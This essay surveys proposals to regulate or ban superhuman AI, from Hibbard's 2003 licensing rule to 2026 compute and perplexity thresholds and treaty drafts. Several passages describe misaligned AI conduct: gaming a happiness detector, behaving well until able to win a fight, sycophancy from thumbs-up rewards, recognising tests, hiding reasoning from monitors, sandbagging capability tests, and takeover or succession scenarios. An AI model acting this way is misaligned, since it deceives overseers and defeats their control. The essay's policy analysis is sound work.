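- **Human happiness** is whatever a separate algorithm recognises as happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Experts in human behaviour would train this algorithm on examples.
- **N** is high enough to spare ordinary uses of computers and low enough to exclude machines much more intelligent than people. Hibbard guessed 10¹⁵, or a million billion.

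Owners of harmless learning systems above the limit could apply for exemptions, and courts would settle disputes.

Hibbard described a strict scheme for enforcing this and a looser one. Under the strict scheme, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, much as only the government may build nuclear weapons. Several teams within the project could work on competing designs, and its huge budget would draw talented people away from illegal work. Under the looser scheme, the government would also license outside projects. Inspectors would join their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were obeying the rule. Under both schemes, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews.

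Hibbard's first proposal for finding illegal projects focused on chips, which are used everywhere but made in few factories. Manufacturers could build a lock into every chip above a certain speed. If the chip detected that it was part of a large cluster working on one connected problem, it would shut down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Hibbard borrowed the idea from a copyright-protection scheme that he opposed. A government could also ban open sales of fast chips and supply them only to inspected computing centres. Police could recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people, and people take bribes and fall out with each other. Internationally, treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

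The looser scheme looks better than the strict one. A state monopoly would give one government sole access to the most powerful AI, and a coup would be easiest under those conditions. Competing teams might catch each other's engineering mistakes, but they would all answer to the same officials.

Hibbard also thought enforcement would be necessary only until the Singularity, after which safe superhuman machines would take over the job. This is an odd ending for a plan meant to keep the public in control, because if nobody can dismiss the machines that enforce the rule, voters can never reverse their decision.

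### Happiness read from faces

Yudkowsky replied the same day that the rule rewards the signs of happiness, which a machine could produce without making anyone's life better. It could give everyone a drug that causes euphoria, or replace people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" whose faces the algorithm would recognise as happy.

The incentive could be strong. Suppose the algorithm scores each face from 0 to 1 and the machine tries to maximise the total. Eight billion people with an average score of 0.7 produce a total of 5.6 billion. A quintillion mannequins with perfect smiles, each scoring 1, produce 10¹⁸, about 180 million times as much. Maximising the average instead would not help, because the mannequins would average 1 and the people 0.7.

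The rule would also appear to work at first. Yudkowsky pointed out that the machine would behave well while it lacked the physical power to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. During that time, inspectors would see contented people and an obedient machine, and would have no reason to withhold a certificate.

Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, freedom, good health and meaningful work, and would try to promote these in the long term rather than settle for the immediate signal. He wrote that babies first love their mothers for warmth and milk, and that these simple values grow into something richer. As an example, he said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

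This confuses knowing what people value with having a reason to provide it. A superhuman machine would know that mannequins are not happy, but its training would reward whatever the algorithm recognised as happiness, and better knowledge of the world would also help it find ways to fool the algorithm. People understand happiness well too, and some take drugs anyway. Training might produce a machine that cared about people in the way Hibbard hoped, but inspectors could not use his rule to tell whether it had.

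A mild version of the problem has already occurred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Users had given higher ratings to answers that pleased them, even when other answers would have served them better.

Hibbard's best reply was that the same argument defeats any concrete definition of a good outcome. The institute had avoided this problem only by leaving words such as "good" and "valid" undefined, which would let a company interpret them however it liked. So a regulator has to choose between a precise standard that a machine can satisfy in the wrong way and a vague one that the builder can interpret to its own advantage.

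Hibbard kept working on the technical side of the problem. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, on his website, he lists a 2012 paper that would define a machine's goals in terms of its model of the world, so that the machine would score badly if it deceived itself. That December, the Singularity Institute gave him a prize for the best AI safety paper at a conference.

Without the clause about happiness, the rule is simply that nobody may run a very powerful learning machine until inspectors have approved its design. This is specific, and a government could try to enforce it. Whether it would have met the rest of Yudkowsky's challenge depends on whether inspectors can recognise a safe design.

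### The consent of the governed

Hibbard gave reasons for public control that did not depend on his rule. He wrote that people resist changes that others force on them, and that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe Singularity for it should also ask for its consent. He also argued that the machine would take on the values of whichever institution built it, so the only safe builder would be a democratic government backed by an aggressive public movement.

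Yudkowsky answered that democracy has no "divine right" and is not infallible. He thought that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and that Hibbard had just demonstrated the sort of mistake that would kill everyone.

But Hibbard, not Congress, had made the mistake. He had written the rule alone in three days, and had said that professionals would need to refine it. Within hours of its publication, a critic found the main flaw, which is how public debate over a bill is supposed to work. Debate would help much less with a flaw that stayed hidden until the machine was too strong to stop. Yudkowsky was right to worry about such flaws, but leaving the design to a private institute would not remove them.

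Three years later, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its safe design without government action? This is a good question, because a safe design doesn't protect people from a builder who ignores it.

James Hughes, a sociologist, made a broader case for democratic control in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He wanted people to be free to improve their bodies and minds with technology, and democratic governments to make sure that the technology was safe and available to everyone. He therefore disagreed both with the libertarians on the Extropian list and with those who wanted bans. In a later essay, which Hibbard recommended, Hughes proposed a global system for regulating dangerous technologies and compared it to the control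 of nuclear and biological weapons. But *Citizen Cyborg* is mostly about altering people, so it gives less guidance on what a law for machines should require.

People with different politics will want different amounts of regulation. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) tried to find advice that most of these people could accept. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's existing views, rather than arguing for one political theory. If someone normally gives a goal the weight X, they should give it a new weight, f<sub>Y</sub>(X), under the special circumstances Y. In the simplest case, f adds the same amount for everybody. A libertarian and a socialist would then both put more weight on, say, international coordination than they do now, but would still disagree about how much it deserves.

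They grouped their criteria into efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency covers the size of the benefits and the risk of losing them. Here they would judge a policy partly by how much good safety work gets done under it and whether it prevents races in which developers skip precautions to finish first. They also wanted the benefits to arrive soon enough for people now alive to enjoy them.

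Hibbard's licences do fairly well on safety work, since a project could not go ahead without it. They do worse on speed, and a national licence does not address a race with another country. Bostrom and his co-authors do not explain how to weigh these aims against each other, and they say concrete policies will need further work. Their method can persuade a sceptic to move towards regulation, but somebody still has to decide which machines the law covers.

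### What to count

Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second seemed generous in 2003. It was 25 times the speed of the world's fastest computer at the time, the Earth Simulator in Japan, which ran at about 4 × 10¹³. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in places like the Earth Simulator.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Its successor, the B200, performs more than twice as many. The rule would therefore apply to even a single chip, and Nvidia has sold millions of these chips. An agency that granted exemptions case by case would spend its time reviewing applications from hospitals and university laboratories.

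The rule also doesn't specify how precise the operations must be. In the more precise 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for weather models, an H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so reaching the limit would take fifteen of them. A company and its regulator could therefore both count correctly and get answers that differ by a factor of fifteen.

The proposed lock on chips is even more outdated. Hibbard suggested restricting chips faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N, which is 10¹² or 10¹¹ operations per second, and thought 10¹² would be plenty for home use. A PlayStation 5 performs about 10¹³. The lock would also have missed one of his own examples, in which Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles to build an unsafe machine in Kazakhstan. Together the consoles would have run at about six times N, but each ran at only about 6 × 10⁹, too slow to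 need a lock.

Later rules mostly use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. It equals the number of chips times the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the number of seconds they run. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It reaches 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

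| Chips (10¹⁵ operations per second, 40% use) | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 790 years | 7,900 years |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A limit on the total therefore restricts the giant project but not the hospital, as Hibbard wanted. It also lets a regulator concentrate on a few very large sites.

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. If they need only a third as much each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take under 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. "Most" includes small, cheap models, so the largest may still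 have exceeded the threshold. Even so, a law with this threshold would miss much of what a leading company releases.

A government could lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction would subject more harmless projects to regulation. One of Hibbard's "wild cards" anticipated the extreme case, a program that reached human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. He admitted that no plan for regulation could cover every contingency.

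Lawmakers could also regulate companies by size. The Frontier Act, a bill that six members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would make audits depend on a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to what a company's models can do. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

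### Amodei's outline of a law

Amodei (2026) would rather regulate capability directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks the industry needs to slow down enough to control its direction.

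Amodei's outline goes beyond the assessments, tests and waiting period that Sacks objected to. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it, when they use it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine its abilities in biology and cyberattack, and the danger of losing control of it. Regulators could block its training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set these thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them.

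The rules on internal use matter because a superhuman model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Hibbard's rule had the same advantage, since it applied to machines whether or not they were sold.

Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. He compares AI with aviation and medicines, where safety is compulsory, and argues that self-regulation is not enough because one careless company could endanger everybody.

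The most original part is the waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one. It would last 60 to 90 days, though the agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor with no human involvement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait would give human researchers time to study the new model.

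The wait addresses the mechanism in Good's argument. Even if designing and training a successor took no time, a 90-day wait would limit AI to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. The effect of the wait would also grow as AI research sped up. An extra 90 days lengthens a one-year cycle by a quarter but makes a one-month cycle four times as long.

However, the rule limits the number of steps, not their size. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, four generations in a year would bring a 16-fold gain, and six a 64-fold gain. A company might also split one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as "much stronger". The agency would need a good measure of capability to prevent this.

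Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports most of the outline but doubts it would have much force. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he expects that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without taking the exercise seriously. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own. He also asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. Hibbard proposed inspectors who could refuse a licence. Amodei's regulators would need similar powers and enough expertise to use them.

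### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on "perplexity" and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026).

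A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions. Suppose a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of ½ and ⅛. The average of −log p is log 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

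On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other tests. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned machine might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

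That last point goes further than most warnings about AI with the wrong goals, because it implies that even a well-behaved machine could end human self-government. But Altman and Brockman gave no number for the first limit and did not say who would enforce it. They asked for shared standards and commitments from every leading company but did not call for a law.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but thought that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first comes from the way companies train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for things like solving problems and writing working code. Loss measures only the first stage. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores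 from Anthropic's version of a general index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. They could easily change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

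Anthropic competes with OpenAI and produced the capability scores itself, so the comparison may not be neutral. But Pachocki had also acknowledged that his measure misses advances outside pretraining, so the disagreement is about whether an incomplete limit is worth having.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of how a company could cheat a rule that set a minimum perplexity for AI models. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token with a Z in it, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice that trick. They would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divided text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, since there can be honest reasons for both.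 Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent auditors who can read the training code and data, and an independent body to settle disputes.

They also worry about an "overhang". While a limit is in force, researchers may keep discovering better methods that nobody is allowed to use in full. If the limit then lapses, or someone steals the methods, AI could improve suddenly. They would prefer to restrict that research too, but they think even a temporary limit could provide useful time.

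It is uncertain how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose developers publish the trained files. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of published models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under the limit. Progress might be faster than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would spend more on other ways of improving their models.

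A delay of that size would be valuable, and Kaplan's first objection doesn't show that a limit on loss would do harm. His third objection is more serious, since a limit that pushed companies towards riskier training could leave people less safe. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That combination seems better than any single number, but companies could manipulate some of these measures too, for example by training a model to do badly on a capability test.

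### What Hibbard's regulator would still need to know

Nobody in the November debate repeated Hibbard's worst mistake, which was to propose writing a machine's goals into law. But the participants still faced his choice between precise and vague standards. A developer can manipulate a precise measure such as perplexity, or generously interpret a vague standard such as "sufficient safeguards". Altman and Brockman accept that applying their standards will require some judgement, but they do not say who would exercise it.

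Yudkowsky's warning about a machine that behaves well until it can win is also still relevant. In automated tests, Anthropic found less misaligned behaviour in models with larger-scale pretraining, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes this result less reassuring. He added that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may reveal less. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model, which may be hardest to establish for the models that matter most.

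Hibbard also wanted the public to be in charge. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they did not propose how society would decide. Amodei's plan is closer to Hibbard's in this respect, because his agency would get its powers from a law that a legislature could amend or repeal. The plan leaves open how much experts should decide and how much voters should.

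The proposals also differ on who has to prove that a model is safe or unsafe. Hibbard's licensed designers had to convince the inspectors. Altman and Brockman expect developers to demonstrate their safeguards, but don't name an inspector. Amodei would create a regulator, but under part of his plan it could block a model only if the risk was unacceptable, and it might have to prove that. If nobody can tell whether a superhuman model is safe, Hibbard's inspectors would have to refuse the licence, while Amodei's regulator might have to let the company continue.

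## The view that humanity must choose whether to build it at all

Hibbard and Amodei wanted laws that would let people build superhuman AI if they did so safely. Other writers thought society first had to decide whether to build it at all. Even a perfectly run licensing scheme could leave people sharing the planet with something far more intelligent than they are, and a society might reasonably not want that.

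Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who trained as a physicist and then designed "artificial brains", raised the question early. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article in *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) predicted that computers could have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones within one human generation, and that researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He called the resulting machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He thought twenty-first-century politics would probably revolve around who or what should be the dominant species on Earth, and he asked for a world conference to debate the question.

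*The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis 1990), a companion essay for philosophers, compares AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom thought hard about what splitting the atom would mean for humanity. De Garis expected artilects to be harder to control than bombs, which are stupid, because an artilect would experiment on its own design and keep the changes that worked, much as evolution does. Designers might give the first version a moral code, but later changes would be partly random, so nobody could be sure the code would survive.

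He also saw that somebody would have to enforce a decision not to build artilects. He hoped for a skeleton world government within a generation, but thought military rivalry might keep the research going until it was too late.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expected artilects to divide people as capitalism and communism had. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a later conference paper, describes three camps:

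- **Cosmists** want to build artilects. They think human concerns look petty in a universe billions of years old, and that the destiny of the species is to create a higher form of being. For many of them this would take the place of religion.
- **Terrans** want to forbid artilects. They fear that machines so far above people might treat them as pests, and the thought of their children turning into something alien horrifies them.
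- **Cyborgs** want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

De Garis thought Cyborgs would make the quarrel worse, although some of them hope that everyone will join them and the quarrel will disappear. The added components could outperform the original brain so greatly that an advanced Cyborg would hardly differ from an artilect, and the growing number of Cyborgs would frighten the Terrans into acting sooner. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would give people more options, but Terrans would see it as just another way of building an artilect.

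The Terrans' best argument is that Cosmists who build artilects put everyone at risk, including those who wanted no part in it. In *The Artilect War*, an early version of his book of the same name, de Garis (2001) has the Terrans add that the risk is certain to stay at zero only if nobody ever builds an artilect. That is true, but people accept some risk in everything else they do, and giving up a technology also means living with the dangers it might have removed.

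The Cosmists' arguments have a different weakness. Three of the six that de Garis gives them are only predictions that human curiosity, the size of the future robot industry and the rivalry between the American and Chinese armed forces will make artilects impossible to stop. These predictions don't show that artilects would be good.

De Garis himself was torn. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he wrote that he would love people to remember him as the father of the artificial brain, but not as the "father of gigadeaths". He said that a true Cosmist would have kept quiet and carried on working, but that he wanted humanity to have the chance to stop artilects if it chose. Still, he did not think work on artificial brains should stop yet.

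### Why he expected a war, and why others did not

"Gigadeath" was his word for a war that kills billions, which he expected late in this century. His argument runs as follows:

1. Terrans believe that the survival of the species is at stake, so they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk everybody.
2. They cannot wait, because people would lose any fight against artilects that already existed. They therefore have to strike first.
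3. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning as well as anyone, so they arm themselves in advance.
4. With the weapons of the late twenty-first century, the resulting war kills billions.

For the last step he extended a curve of deaths in major wars. He put the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. That is a 50- to 100-fold rise in 130 years, and another such rise would give 2.5 to 10 billion deaths by 2075. But a curve through three wars is weak evidence, and the great powers have avoided fighting each other on that scale since 1945, although their weapons have become far deadlier.

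De Garis was often told that all this was science fiction, and his estimates did sound like it. He reckoned that the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, because it has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections that signal ten times a second. If Moore's law continued, engineers would store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. A hand-held device would then contain about 10²⁴ bits, each able to switch 10¹⁵ times a second, making it roughly a trillion trillion times faster than the brain.

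Engineers did not reach that density by 2020. De Garis's colleagues also accused him of assuming that enough memory and speed would add up to intelligence. He replied that nature assembles an intelligent creature from molecules every time a baby develops, so it can be done, and that better tools would eventually show neuroscientists how. This is a fair argument that such a machine is possible, but it doesn't establish when one could be built. In 1997, Hal Finney told the Extropians about de Garis's plan for a brain of a million artificial neurons and joked that the machines had some way to go before they took over.

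In *Hugo de Garis*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew de Garis slightly, found his politics less convincing than his science. If another world war came, Goertzel expected it to be about religion, money or national pride. But he accepted that the dilemma was real, and thought it would become a huge part of public debate, mixed with older disputes.

Goertzel was right to separate the forecast of disagreement from the forecast of war. People can disagree bitterly for decades, as they do about abortion, and still leave the matter to legislatures and courts. War would follow only if each side concluded that no vote or treaty would restrain the other.

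De Garis noticed that, unlike the losers of an ordinary election, Terrans who lost could not try again, because the artilects would already exist. This makes the issue more dangerous than most, since a group that believes it has one last chance is more likely to turn to violence. A political process that people trust therefore matters more here than in most disputes.

So far the division looks milder than he predicted. At the end of his talks he used to ask the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe people out, and the vote usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. His audiences had chosen to attend a lecture on the subject, so they may not have been typical. Current campaigns against superhuman AI draw support from both left and right, and they use petitions and lawsuits.

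### Machines as descendants

The Cosmists of the artilect war are imaginary, but well-known researchers have held similar views. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) that intelligent machines would be humanity's offspring. They would inherit human culture, though not human genes, and could take it to places where human bodies cannot survive. He thought people should give the machines every advantage and bow out once humans had nothing left to contribute.

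In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robot companies would compete for matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He compared this to the fate of many South American marsupials after mammals arrived from the north. He therefore wanted governments to build the law into the minds of the machines that ran the companies. He also wanted governments to tax the companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the pension age to zero.

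Moravec, who expected machines to replace people, gave legislatures a larger role than Yudkowsky did. But his plan depends on governments still being able to enforce laws against companies far more intelligent than the governments themselves. It also creates the dependence that worried Kulveit and colleagues, since citizens would live on payments from a state that no longer needed them.

Moravec thought the arrangement might last a long time, partly because the most ambitious machines would go into space. According to *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), Moravec expected those machines to leave Earth alone for a while as their skills matured, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists into space and try to destroy them.

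Moravec at least hoped that people would live comfortably. Yudkowsky's *Principles* of 2001 went much further, allowing that a superintelligence might be worth creating even if it were certain to exterminate humanity. He did not want this "Shiva-Singularity", and hoped for a future in which everyone could grow without limit. But he thought dying "in the creation of something better" would be much less pointless than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology.

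He reasoned that humanity could not stay as it was. Sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He cited the empty night sky as evidence, arguing that if a species could continue forever with minds like ours, some older species would have done so and would have filled the universe by now, including Earth. But intelligent life may be very rare. He also admitted that no outcome he could think of fitted the empty sky, and a species that became superintelligent would presumably spread as well.

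He even allowed that if superintelligent minds broke people up for their atoms, the machines might be right, and people might agree if they understood the issue well enough. All of this depends on the machines being better than people in a sense that matters morally, because if they were merely more intelligent, everyone's death would achieve nothing.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the most prominent recent defender of succession. In a talk in 2023 he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think it inevitable:

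1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton sees the change as a major stage in the history of the universe, in which life that merely copies itself gives way to beings that other beings have designed. He thinks people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring and take pride in them or see them as strangers and be horrified, and he prefers pride.

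Sutton's first premise, the political one, describes how things are now, but people have sometimes agreed to ban a particular thing, such as chemical weapons, without agreeing on how to run the world. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because the most intelligent people do not reliably gain power. Even if machines are bound to succeed people within a thousand years, it might still be much better to prevent that from happening in the next ten. Sutton compares the succession to that of parents and children, but parents who welcome their successors don't usually expect to be killed by them.

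### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky later rejected his own version of this argument. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he recalled reasoning as a young man that if there was a true morality, a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and follow it, and if there was none, nothing mattered and there was nothing to lose. Either way, he had concluded, he should build the machine as soon as possible.

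The reasoning overlooked a third possibility, that some things matter greatly to people and a machine could understand them perfectly without caring about them. His work on Friendly AI began as a backup plan for this possibility, which he first considered a small risk. By 2003 he thought of an AI as a physical process that steers the world towards whatever its design happens to favour. He concluded that his earlier plan, if carried out, would have killed everyone despite his good intentions.

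This changed his opinion of what superintelligence would do, but not yet his opinion of bans. For years he still hoped that his Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, would learn to build a safe machine before anyone else built an unsafe one. The institute worked on the mathematics of the problem, but in 2020 it reported that its main line of research had largely failed. Meanwhile, companies were making rapid progress with neural networks that nobody fully understood. He therefore no longer had a reason to protect AI research from governments.

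By March 2023 Yudkowsky had largely abandoned the principle of nonsuppression. He wrote in *Time* magazine that a proposed six-month pause was far too short. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and limit the computing power that anyone, including governments and armies, could use for training. The limit would fall as methods improved. He wrote that countries should fear a violation of the ban more than a shooting war.

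Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers do not design a modern AI system piece by piece. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and nobody knows what most of those numbers do. Rewarding good behaviour in training does not determine what the system will pursue later. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, for example, but people invented contraception. A superintelligence with strange aims would have uses for the matter and energy that people need, and it would win a conflict over them, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake, as Bostrom had warned.

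The title states this more confidently than the argument allows. Training might produce aims close enough to what people want, and nobody has yet built such a machine to find out. But a ban can be justified without anything near certainty, because a 10% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to 800 million expected deaths.

### What a refusal would forbid

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for refusal in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. Reading Moravec, among others, had disturbed him. Building an atomic bomb takes rare materials and a large industry, but Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would eventually let small groups do comparable damage with knowledge alone. The products of these technologies, unlike bombs, might also copy themselves.

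Joy's answer was relinquishment: people would stop developing technologies that were too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He proposed inspections like those for biological weapons but on a much larger scale, and an oath for scientists modelled on the one for doctors. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons of its own accord, and that countries had later banned biological and chemical weapons by treaty.

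Under those treaties, countries give up weapons but remain free to practise biology and chemistry. Joy wanted people to give up some of the science as well, but never specified exactly which knowledge was too dangerous. In later proposals, others have tried to draw a clearer line.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw theirs around computation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft sets limits on training:

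- Anyone may use up to 10²² operations without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer has to report the plan in advance, and an international agency can refuse or pause it.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from special exemptions.
- Further training of a finished model is illegal above 10²³. This includes any model that already exists when the treaty takes effect.

Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a site the agency monitors. At 40% use, sixteen H100s take about eighteen days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. An owner who stayed within the chip limit would therefore find it hard to break the training limit in secret.

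These limits would forbid new training runs of even 10²⁴ operations. By 2025, about thirty models had already used more than ten times that many, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a later version of the agreement. The first was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

A fixed limit on computation, like California's threshold, would gradually become less effective as better methods allowed developers to train equally capable AI with less computation. MIRI's proposed agreement therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and faster AI chips, while allowing AI for uses such as medical diagnosis. Limiting computation would thus also require giving up some knowledge, as Joy suggested, and researchers would again have to ask officials what they may study.

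MIRI proposes that the United States and China start an agreement and invite other countries to join. Those two would have to agree on every decision. A member could leave with a year's notice, giving the others time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members could make targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on sites where superintelligence was being developed.

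MIRI argues that frightened states might attack anyway, and that inspections would give them an alternative. But the Terrans used similar logic to justify their first strike. Unlike their plan, the agreement would target facilities instead of a whole movement, require attackers to limit harm to bystanders, and let a government avoid attack by stopping the work. Whether rivals could sustain such an agreement is a separate problem.

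The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a short statement on 22 October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time of CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

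A text this short can attract many people because it leaves a lot open. A signatory writing in Asia Times called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it only required adequate safety measures and was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. If Russell is right, the statement is close to Hibbard's licensing scheme. But a licensing agency could approve a machine it judged safe, while under the statement the public could still refuse it.

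The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. According to its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who didn't choose the answer supporting unregulated development. The 64% figure is a better measure of support for refusal, and it is still a large majority.

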